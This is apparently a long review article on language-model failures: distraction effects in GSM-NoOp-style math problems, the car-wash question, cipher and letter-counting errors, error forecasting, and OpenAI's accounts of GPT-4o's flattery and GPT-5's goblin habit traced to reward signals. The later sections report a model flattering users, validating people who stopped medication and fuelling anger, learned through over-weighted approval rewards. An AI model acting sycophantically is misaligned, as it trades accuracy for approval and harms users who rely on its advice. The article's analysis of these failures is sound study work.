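In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that the drops are not significant under these assumptions, but they rejected the assumptions. In their view, someone who understands a school problem solves every version of it and someone who doesn't solves none, so answers shouldn't be modelled as weighted coin tosses. This reply holds only if a reasoner almost never makes arithmetic slips, but Ivanova and colleagues found that two of the tested models did make them, and more often as the numbers got longer.

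The templates had made the numbers bigger. In the toy problem, the original total was 62, but the template draws it from between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5 mini would get all three sums in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. That difference of 4.5 points is almost as large as the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, though it comes from a single template. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was under one point.

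Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open-weight models and used a statistical method that allows for some questions being harder than others. Eight models showed a significant change in accuracy. The researchers confirmed that numbers in the new problems tend to be larger, and once they corrected for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. The remaining causes seemed to differ from model to model. Microsoft's Phi-2 stopped losing accuracy when it wrote a short program to do the arithmetic, which suggests that it had chosen the right steps but miscalculated. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B were the only models for which the researchers found no better explanation than patterns learned in training.

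A drop that is not statistically significant may still be real, particularly with so few original questions. But the evidence from changed numbers is too weak to support a general claim about reasoning. The evidence from irrelevant statements is much stronger, since Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse on GSM-NoOp.

### Are the added statements really irrelevant?

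People usually have a reason for mentioning a fact in a question, so a solver may sensibly assume that it matters. This assumption is reasonable for some GSM-NoOp problems. In one, a buyer gets 10 loaves at \$9 and 10 muffins at \$3, and the problem is to find how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" some of each. The official answer ignores the donation and gives \$60. Both o1 models removed the donated items first and answered \$39, which is a possible reading of an odd question. In other problems, the extra fact is more clearly irrelevant. When a question gave current prices, asked what a customer should pay now, and added that prices had been 10% lower last year, o1-preview used last year's prices.

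*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) measured how much ambiguity matters. Apple never released GSM-NoOp, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write a new distracting statement for each of 1,000 problems. Of these statements, 945 were usable, and GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of them to be irrelevant. It rejected, for example, a remark that three of a basketball player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could change his total. It accepted a remark that four of the boys in a problem were siblings of some of the girls.

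On the full set, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as the models in the original study. On the 117 screened problems, these three models lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the losses was distinguishable from zero.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* partly attributes this to progress since 2024. But the August 2024 version of GPT-4o also did well on the screened problems, so the choice of statements seems to matter more than the age of the model.

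The screening depended on which model judged the statements. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of them, while Claude Opus 4.6, used as a second judge, would have kept 36%, and the two often disagreed about borderline cases. A language model may also tend to approve statements that rarely mislead language models. If so, the screening removed some genuine failures along with the unfair questions. The kiwi problem may be one of these failures, since a strict judge might call it ambiguous, but few readers would leave small kiwis out of the count.

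### People are distracted too

The second step of the argument describes an ideal solver, and real people fall short of that ideal. *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems* (2025) cites psychological studies by Hoyer, Rebok and Sved on irrelevant information and age differences in adults' problem solving, and by Pasolunghi and colleagues on poor problem solvers, among others. If irrelevant facts can mislead people who can reason, then being misled does not prove that a model can't reason.

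How much these mistakes count against the models depends on how often people make them too. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that they would not expect such variable results from a grade-school student who understood the math, but they tested no students. A fair comparison would give children and models the same GSM-NoOp problems. If a third of the children also subtracted the small kiwis, GPT-4o's score would look ordinary.

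### Where the error arises in one model

The debate so far has relied only on models' answers, which don't show how the models reached them. Qu and Gomes (2026) studied the internal workings of Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*. They found that the model solves a math problem in four stages. By about layer 22 it has dropped story details such as names, by layer 36 it has determined which operations to perform, at layer 40 it brings in the numbers, and by the last layer it has the result.

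To find the faulty stage, the researchers paired problems that differed only in one added sentence. Both versions of the sentence contained the same numbers, but the model answered correctly when it was a neutral description and incorrectly when it was a distraction. They then ran the model on the distracting problem and, at a chosen layer, replaced its hidden states for the problem text with those from the neutral one. Up to layer 22, this fully restored the probability of the right answer. By layer 36, it had only about a tenth of that effect, so the model's choice of the wrong operations must have become fixed between those layers.

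Attention heads carry information from one part of a text to another. Qu and Gomes identified 134 heads in these layers that reduced the model's use of the distracting sentence. When they doubled the output of those heads, the model solved 51% of the problems it had previously got wrong. Doubling the output of a similar number of randomly chosen heads elsewhere in the model solved 19%, so the choice of heads accounts for roughly 32 points of the improvement. Switching off the 134 heads, together with 163 others that increased the model's use of the distracting sentence, reduced accuracy on ordinary problems from 100% to 2%. Annotators found that 91% of the resulting errors were wrong or missing operations.

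A behavioral test could not show this, and it counts against a crude version of the pattern-matching claim, in which the model links the surface of a question directly to an answer. The model has a stage for choosing operations, and distraction disrupts it. It is still unclear whether the model makes that choice by reasoning or by recalling a familiar plan, because either could happen in layers 22 to 36. Qu and Gomes also picked distractions plausible enough to mislead, so some may be ambiguous in the way *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes.

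### What has disappeared and what remains

Changing the numbers in a problem already had little effect on the best models of 2024; GPT-4o's accuracy, for instance, moved by a tenth of a point. Adding clearly irrelevant statements no longer measurably lowers the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5, at least on the 117 screened problems. Models still tend to use any number that might conceivably matter, but many of those errors are as much the question writer's fault as the model's.

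Adding sentences unrelated to the problem avoids that dispute. For CatAttack (2025), Rajeev and colleagues used an automated search on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, to find short texts that caused errors when added to math problems, then tested those texts on stronger reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1. Adding the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer, and the additions as a whole raised it by more than 300%. Both figures are relative, so a model that normally fails on 1% of problems would still solve about 96% of them after a 300% increase in errors.

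### The car wash

Models that fail the kiwi problem use an irrelevant fact. In a newer kind of failure, models overlook a relevant one when they recommend walking to the car wash. In the post that made the question popular, all four chat assistants recommended walking. Li and colleagues report that the company Opper AI then tested 53 models, and only five answered correctly in every repeated trial. Wu and colleagues reproduce wrong replies from Gemini and DeepSeek. One reply calls the question trickier than it sounds, then recommends walking unless the user has trouble getting around.

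Li and colleagues also varied the distance for the seven models whose probabilities they read directly. They placed the car wash between 10 meters and 100 kilometers away and compared the answers with those for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is fine if the shop is near. Their score is the logarithm of the probability of "walk" divided by the probability of "drive", so a positive score means that the model prefers walking. A model that understood the problem would prefer driving to the car wash at any distance. Instead, the scores for both trips fell with distance in much the same way, and approximately:

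car-wash score = coffee-shop score − a constant

The need to bring the car made driving somewhat more likely but did not determine the answer by itself. The six models that recommended walking at 100 meters switched to driving between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, got the answer right almost by accident, because it only weakly preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 meters away, with a score of 0.9. Subtracting its constant of 2.5 gives −1.6, which makes "drive" about five times as likely as "walk".

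This looks more like weighing cues than applying a rule, and it is better evidence for the pattern-matching view than the changed numbers were. However, the method forced the models to answer immediately, so it doesn't show what they would answer after reasoning.

In another test, Li and colleagues let ten models respond normally. The test has 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit, such as replacing a couch with a lamp, removes the need for the more laborious option. The table shows how often some of the models chose that option.

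| | When it was needed (%) | When it was not needed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 31 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 39 |
| People | 96 | 10 |

Claude Opus 4.6 would have scored perfectly on a test with only the first kind of question. The second column shows that part of this success came from a habit of choosing the cautious option. People also made both kinds of error, and their figures look better than they otherwise would because the researchers kept only questions on which most raters agreed.

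Changing the prompt can change the answer, but not reliably. Jo found that telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user's car, including where it was parked, produced the right answer in 30% of runs, far less often than telling it to lay out the situation and task first. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* reports that this instruction, used alone, worked in all of 100 further runs on Sonnet 4.6. The instruction mostly failed within some longer system prompts. With one of them, 7 of 20 replies noted that the car had to be at the car wash, but only two of those seven clearly recommended driving.

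Li and colleagues found a similar limit with GPT-5.4. One prompt raised its accuracy by 9 points on questions with a hidden requirement, but on the paired questions the model was no better at identifying when the requirement applied. The prompt apparently made the model answer more cautiously, which raises the score on a test where the cautious answer is always correct.

### The five questions applied to these failures

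Outsiders foresaw the general problem. In 2023, a year before GSM-NoOp, Freda Shi and colleagues showed that irrelevant context lowers accuracy on GSM8K problems. The car wash question seems to have come as a surprise, although inventing it takes no specialist knowledge.

Outsiders were the first to report both failures. Apple's researchers tested other companies' models, and a social media user publicized the car wash problem. It isn't publicly known whether the models' developers had already seen such errors in their own tests, but the models still made them when they reached users.

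Nobody has published how often these failures occur in real use. GSM-NoOp consists entirely of problems designed to mislead, and real users rarely ask whether to walk to a car wash. Failures of the same type may be more common in ordinary requests for advice, when a user doesn't state an obvious requirement.

Qu and Gomes partly explained the error on math problems in one model by tracing it to a range of layers and a set of attention heads. They did not establish what in training made those heads too weak to counteract a distraction. Li and colleagues describe how the answer to the car wash problem depends on distance, but they make no claim about the computation behind it.

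No fix has been shown to work in general. Doubling the output of 134 attention heads left about half of the errors, and Qu and Gomes leave a usable fix to future work. The car-wash instruction mostly fails inside longer system prompts.

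## Ciphers and letter counting: failures that outsiders predicted

Nobody seems to have predicted the car wash failure, but researchers have predicted other failures from two facts about language models. The models are trained mostly to predict likely text, and they receive tokens instead of letters.

### Why unlikely answers should be harder

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued in *Embers of Autoregression* that a model's training task is a good guide to its weaknesses, much as the spine's origin in four-legged animals helps explain why people who walk upright get back pain. Language models are trained to predict each word of internet text from the words before it, which is called autoregression. The researchers therefore predicted that models would make more errors when the correct output is unlikely text, and when the task is rare on the internet, even if a fixed rule determines the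 answer.

Shift ciphers provide a clean test of rule-following. The writer moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and the reader moves it back. In rot-13, which online forums use to hide spoilers, the shift is 13 places, so "own" becomes "bja". Someone who can follow this rule can decode a nonsensical sentence as well as a sensible one.

Bayes' rule shows why a language model might not. The probability that a coded message stands for a particular sentence is proportional to two factors:

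P(sentence | code) ∝ P(code | sentence) × P(sentence)

The first factor is the probability of getting the coded text from a given sentence, and the second is how likely that sentence is as ordinary text. If a solver applies the rule perfectly, the first factor is 1 for the correct sentence and 0 for every other, so the second doesn't affect the answer. A model that has learned the rule only approximately gives some wrong sentences a first factor slightly above zero, and it can then choose one of them if the second factor is high enough.

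McCoy and colleagues tried the sentence "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", whose last word is enciphered as "bjy". Suppose a model's imperfect version of the rule gives "bjy" a probability of 0.9 if the original word was "owl" and 0.01 if it was "own", and that "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl" to end the sentence. The weights are then 0.9 for "owl" and 10 for "own", so the model gives the wrong word a probability of about 92%. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, did answer "own". The researchers claim only that a model's errors should follow this pattern, not that it calculates the two factors separately.

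### What the cipher tests found

The researchers tested GPT-4 on 100 likely sentences from a news site and 100 unlikely ones. They made the unlikely ones by replacing some words in the news sentences with odd words of the same length and then shuffling the result.

| Correct answer | In rot-13 | GPT-4's accuracy on sentences of this kind (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Are they now building a bridge of their own? | Ner gurl abj ohvyqvat n oevqtr bs gurve bja? | 51 |
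| Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own? | Ner gurve whatyr bs qbtf n lrg pyvzovat bja? | 13 |

Other tasks with fixed rules gave similar results. GPT-4 correctly reversed the order of the words in a list 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it was an unlikely one.

As predicted, GPT-4 also did worse on rare tasks. It decoded 82% of messages whose letters were shifted by one place and 76% of those shifted by three, but only 2% of those shifted by two. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common in a large sample of web text, and GPT-4 scored below 3% on all the others. Changing the numbers in school problems barely affected the best models, but new numbers lowered accuracy when they made a familiar formula unfamiliar. GPT-4 was right 33% of the time when it had to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but never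 when it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

A rare task may also be harder in itself. GPT-4 sorted words correctly 80% of the time in alphabetical order and 32% in reverse order, but people might also find reverse order harder. Sorting numbers is a useful check because web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82% and 80% on these, as the theory predicts.

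The "owl" sentence came from the most demanding test, in which the researchers predicted both that the models would fail and which wrong answer they would give. They changed one word in each news sentence to a similar word that made little sense there. Both GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 gave the original, more likely sentence more often than the altered one, which was the correct answer.

GPT-4 did not help identify these weaknesses. After it got 15 questions of this kind wrong, the researchers asked it to rate the difficulty of each from 1 to 10, and it rated every one a 1.

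The tests don't show that people would do better. McCoy and colleagues expected people to depend less on probability, but they didn't test any people. They also cite evidence that readers, too, correct implausible sentences without noticing, so a person decoding the bridge sentence might well write "own".

### Later models

Training a model to reason could weaken the effect, because such training scores answers on correctness, not likelihood. A year later, the same team tested OpenAI's o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). The model's accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. Both figures are far above GPT-4's, but the gap between them is 45 points, compared with 38 for GPT-4.

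The effect of rare tasks shrank much more. GPT-4 succeeded 76% of the time when it had to build a word from the first letters of a list of words, but only 3% of the time when it had to use the second letters. On the same tasks, o1-preview scored 100% and 99.9%. Scores that close to 100% leave no room for a difference, so the researchers made two of the other tasks harder. o1-preview then sorted lists of words that all began with "i" better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also decoded rot-13 better than the rarer rot-12, though only when the answers were not highly likely sentences.

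*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) reports a similar pattern in an independent test of GPT-4o, using 25 texts made of English words and 25 made of nonsense words. With a shift of three, GPT-4o decoded all of the English texts but only 28% of the nonsense texts. When asked to write out the full table of letter substitutions first, it produced correct tables, apart from a few that were not valid code, but it did not apply them reliably. Its answers for nonsense texts at that shift, averaged over encoding and decoding, were still right only 6% of the time.

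Musawi and Lu attribute the gap to memorized pairs of English words and their coded forms, which are most common online for a shift of three. Memorization probably explains part of the gap, since it fell from 72 points at a shift of three to 40 at six and 36 at nine. The gap that remained at the rarer shifts suggests that the likelihood of the answer also matters. However, each group had only 25 texts, so each text counts for 4 points.

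All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and comparable results for the frontier models of 2026 are lacking. A model that can run code could also decode the message with a few lines of Python.

### Counting letters

The second prediction concerns tokens. The best-known example is asking how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry". *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, attributes models' earlier wrong answers to tokens. Researchers had documented models' trouble with letters before this question became popular. Tests from 2022 covered whether a word contains a given letter and which letter comes first or last.

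Tokens make such errors likely but not inevitable. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proves that the count of a letter in a word equals the sum of its counts in the word's tokens. If the software splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", the tokens contain one, zero and two r's, so the word contains three. A model can therefore answer correctly if it has learned how many r's each token contains and adds them up.

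GPT-4 had apparently learned which letters its tokens contain, since it correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words in a test by McCoy and colleagues. Small models also hold some of this information. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on how often a letter occurs in a word, which was always one, two or three times. The models had to answer immediately, and their accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Yet the researchers could train a simple classifier to read the correct number from the hidden states in the early and middle layers. Parts of the last layers then lowered the probability of the correct answer. Tokenization alone can't explain an error if the model has already computed the right number but fails to output it.

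Tokenization does help predict which words models miscount. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) had eight open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters count all the letters in a word. Without step-by-step reasoning, accuracy was 97.7% for English words that form a single token and 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. With reasoning, accuracy rose to 100% and 75%, respectively.

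Words with more tokens also tend to be longer, so the researchers compared English words with random strings of the same lengths. Random strings have shorter tokens, with about 1.9 letters each instead of 3.2, and the models counted the letters in them more accurately. Larni and colleagues conclude that errors arise when one token contains several letters. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the models were right about almost all words like "terminal", which has eight letters in one token. The models may have memorized the lengths of common words and needed to count letters only in rarer ones.

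Other evidence also suggests that tokens play a smaller role. *CharBench* (2025) found that accuracy on questions like the "strawberry" one depended strongly on how many times the letter occurred, and less on how the word was split into tokens. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), models counted the items in a list more accurately when the items were random strings, even though each string contained about four times as many tokens.

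Whether the prediction still holds in 2026 depends on the model and the question. In the word-length test, given four solved examples, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 scored 69.8% with 2 billion parameters, 88.0% with 9 billion and 95.8% with 27 billion. Finding the text between two numbered positions in a document of a few hundred words was far harder, and the best of the eight models succeeded in only 6.75% of cases.

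The closest evidence on frontier models is from November 2025. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the leading models answered the "strawberry" question correctly, but that ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini could still make errors when the question was changed slightly, such as by misspelling the word with an extra "r". The examples are hand-picked screenshots, so they show that the failure still existed but not how common it was. The paper also presents signs that developers had trained recent models on the "strawberry" question itself. If they did, a correct answer to that question is poor evidence that they fixed the general problem.

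### Does human difficulty predict errors?

Most users decide whether to trust an answer without either theory in mind, and they may assume that a system that solves hard problems will also solve easy ones. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested this assumption on several families of models in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They compared models of different sizes, with and without training to follow instructions, on questions whose difficulty for people they had measured.

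The models did better on questions that people found easy, but even the larger models with instruction training made some errors at every level of difficulty. Users therefore can't assume that a model will answer a simple question correctly.

The "less reliable" in the title refers to how the models failed, not to larger models getting fewer answers right. Early models often avoided questions they couldn't answer, whereas later ones more often gave plausible wrong answers, and people checking the answers frequently missed the errors. Wout Schellaert, one of the researchers, concluded in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a press release on the study, that supervision by users is not the solution. Larger models' answers also varied less when the wording of a question changed, though some questions at every level of difficulty remained sensitive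 to wording.

The models in the main study are now several generations old. In a supplement, the researchers collected dozens of similar failures from o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other 2024 models. These are anecdotes, so they can't show whether the failures had become rarer.

### Rating what a question demands

Difficulty for people is a single scale, but a question can be easy in one respect and hard in another. A benchmark score hides this too. DeepSeek-R1's 79.8% on a mathematics competition, for example, doesn't indicate whether it will solve a particular question. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, therefore built a forecast from separate ratings. Several of them had also worked on the *Nature* study. The procedure has four steps:

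1. The researchers wrote scoring guides for 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it combines.
2. A language model used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. A rating of 0 means that a question makes no demand on that scale, and the top rating is "5 or above".
3. The model under test answered the questions. For each scale, the researchers plotted how its success changed as the demand rose, and derived an ability score from the curve.
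4. A forecasting program learned from the ratings and the results, and then estimated the model's chance of success on new questions.

A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. In a simplified example with four scales, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the question demands 4. Unlike a probability alone, this forecast includes a reason that a person can check.

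A forecast can match the average and still be useless for individual questions. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, a forecaster who gives every question an 80% chance will get the total right without identifying a single failure. The area under the ROC curve, a common measure of accuracy, reveals this weakness. It is calculated from all pairs of one question the model answered correctly and one it got wrong. The score is the share of pairs in which the forecast gave the correctly answered question a higher chance of success, with ties counting as half. The constant 80% forecast scores 0.5, no better than guessing, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

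Across 15 models, Zhou and colleagues found that the ratings predicted individual results better than two methods that are hard to interpret, one using numerical representations of the question's text and the other a fine-tuned language model. The advantage was greatest on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks, which matter most to a developer because users ask questions that no benchmark contains. But this doesn't show that the forecasts are safe to rely on for a single answer, and the method requires running each new model on the rated questions first. *Scales++* (2025) used 16 of the scales to select smaller sets of test questions, which reduces the cost of evaluation.

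### Predicting a single answer

The theory explains why GPT-4 makes more cipher errors on unlikely sentences, but it barely improves a yes-or-no prediction of whether GPT-4 will get a given sentence right. If a forecaster predicted success on all 100 likely sentences and failure on all 100 unlikely ones, the area under the ROC curve would be about 0.72, well above chance. Yet only 138 of the 200 predictions would be right, and predicting failure every time would get 136 right.

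A prediction about groups still helps a developer decide what to test or when a model should run code instead of answering directly. Average rates can also be enough to decide whether to release a model, and OpenAI uses real conversations to forecast such rates.

Demand ratings are limited as a way to predict brittleness because they describe what a question requires, which stays mostly the same when a change preserves the question's meaning. The ratings for unusualness and amount of work might change with a strange layout or a much longer prompt, but the others should hardly move. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, got the car wash question right with a short prompt and wrong with a longer one. Both prompts require the same reasoning about the car, so the forecasts would probably be similar, and a tester would have to run both to learn which one fails.

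## Flattery in GPT-4o and goblins in GPT-5: two habits traced to reward signals

Most of the failures so far depended on how someone worded or altered a question. OpenAI has published explanations of two habits that came from further training instead. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, flatter its users. From November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 models mentioned goblins more and more often. OpenAI traced both habits to the reward signals it used in reinforcement learning.

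### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd praise. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. Other replies were potentially dangerous. According to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, the model praised and reassured people even when they said they had stopped taking their medication.

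In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of its two posts on the update, OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

OpenAI watched the early reactions over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started to restore an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

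### How user approval entered the training

OpenAI's reward signals reflect, among other things, whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. What the model learns depends on how much weight each signal gets.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also added fresher data and changed memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a person's earlier conversations. According to OpenAI's "early assessment", each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

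A made-up example shows how changes can pass separately and fail together. Suppose that the main signal gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering reply 5, while user feedback gives them 4 and 9. The total depends on how much each signal counts:

| Weight of main signal | Weight of user feedback | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| 80% | 20% | 7.2 | 5.8 |
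| 60% | 40% | 6.4 | 6.6 |

Suppose two changes to the training each shift 20% of the reward's weight to user approval. A developer who tests each change alone will find that the honest reply still scores higher. But with both changes in place, the flattering reply scores higher, and training makes it more likely. OpenAI has not published the reward weights it actually used.

Other research supports the idea that people reward flattery. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study by Sharma and colleagues of five early chat models, in which replies that matched a user's stated view often earned higher ratings. It also describes experiments by Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 people, published in *Science* in 2026. Advice that validated participants made them less willing to accept responsibility or repair a conflict, but they preferred and trusted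 the assistants that gave it.

Feedback from thumbs buttons may be especially prone to this problem. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply. A ChatGPT user who clicks a thumb does both. Lambert, an informed outsider, infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these clicks and then over-optimized it, so that training produced replies that scored well without being better. OpenAI did not describe the signal in enough detail to confirm this.

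It is harder to show that the thumbs data caused this particular failure. OpenAI's accounts differ in emphasis. Its shorter first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer post said that several changes may each have played a part, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *The New York Times*, report more definitely that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. OpenAI has not published a direct test, which would repeat the training without the thumbs signal and compare the two models.

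It is also unclear how new the thumbs feedback signal was. In a comment on OpenAI's post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published under the same title, Willison (2025) was surprised that the company seemed to be using this data in training for the first time. Yet OpenAI's first post describes thumbs feedback as an ordinary part of training. Both could be true if OpenAI used the feedback less directly to train earlier models.

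### Why the tests did not stop the release

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those it used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. Its safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users, not the harm flattery does to well-meaning ones.

High scores on ability tests were poor evidence that a model behaved well. Wu, Li and colleagues review a study in which Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to sound warmer. The warmer models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks where mistakes have serious consequences, and they affirmed false beliefs more often. Their scores on standard benchmarks did not drop.

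The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their behavior with everyone else's. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users preferred the replies from the winning version, known internally as HH, and that it made them more likely to return each day. The test had little chance of exposing the problem because it judged the model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same feedback that had helped to train it. If people click thumbs-up for flattery, a more flattering model will look better in both training and the test.

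OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new model before release, a step it calls a "vibe check", and some of them thought this one felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users, and three employees said the team had set up an internal chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. Otherwise, OpenAI's post understates how well its staff had identified the problem.

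OpenAI released the update because users in the A/B test liked it, and later called that decision wrong. Willison considers the decision the company's biggest mistake. The critique *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* argues that a company shouldn't launch a model while its testers sense a problem that nobody can explain, and that testers should be able to veto a launch.

If testers could veto any model that felt off, they would also block some good ones. Lambert points out that new models often seem a little strange and that it is hard to say exactly what is wrong with them. Outsiders can't tell how reliable these testers are, because OpenAI has not published how often they raised similar doubts about models that turned out well.

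Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) what a sycophancy test would have shown. Even a bad result might not have stopped the release, because at the time OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, not to block releases. OpenAI later promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for stopping a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. It also promised sycophancy evaluations and, for some releases, an early trial with volunteers.

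Lambert argues that GPT-4o's flattery was an error in training and testing, and the post-mortem fits his view. Some people suspected instead that OpenAI had wanted a flattering model and withdrew it only because of the complaints. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the share of people who return daily or weekly had become an important measure within the company. A developer that picks the version with the highest return rate can end up with a flattering model even if nobody asked for flattery.

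### What the rollback left in place

Restoring the earlier version did not remove the sycophancy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included GG, the late March version that OpenAI had just restored. The company did not restore an older version because it would have lost GG's gains in math, science and coding.

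In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The company still had a commercial reason to choose models that people find pleasant.

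The source of the thumbs data also remained. OpenAI said it would revise how it uses feedback and give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* notes that the company did not promise to stop training on users' clicks. It is hard to say how much sycophancy persists today. Wu, Li and colleagues reviewed the evidence up to October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of the newest models.

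### How OpenAI traced the goblins

A habit of using certain words is easier to investigate than flattery because software can count the words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) describes an investigation in which each result narrowed down the possible causes.

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in the search. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The rise did not seem alarming, and OpenAI looked for the cause only after GPT-5.4 showed a larger increase.

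One of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose, called "Nerdy", accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average response without that personality. If the model had simply picked up a fashion from the internet, OpenAI would have expected the mentions to be spread more evenly.

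The Nerdy system prompt was an obvious possible cause because it instructed the model to be playful and to enjoy the world's strangeness. But the habit had grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it. The company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with others written for the same task. One reward signal, designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. If the words had not affected the scores, the figure should have been around 50%.

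Comparing outputs for the same task rules out the possibility that some tasks tend to produce both goblins and high scores, but it does not show that the word itself raised the scores. A reply with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways too, and the signal was meant to reward playfulness. OpenAI could have separated the two effects by replacing "goblin" with a neutral word in otherwise identical replies and scoring them again. It did not report such a test, the number of datasets or the size of the difference in scores. The distinction may not matter much for finding the source of the habit, since either kind of reward would make goblins more common.

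### How the habit spread to other conversations

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the model also mentioned goblins without it. To find out why, the company tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions had tripled from 20 to 60 per thousand responses with the prompt, they might have risen from 0.3 to 0.9 without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training.

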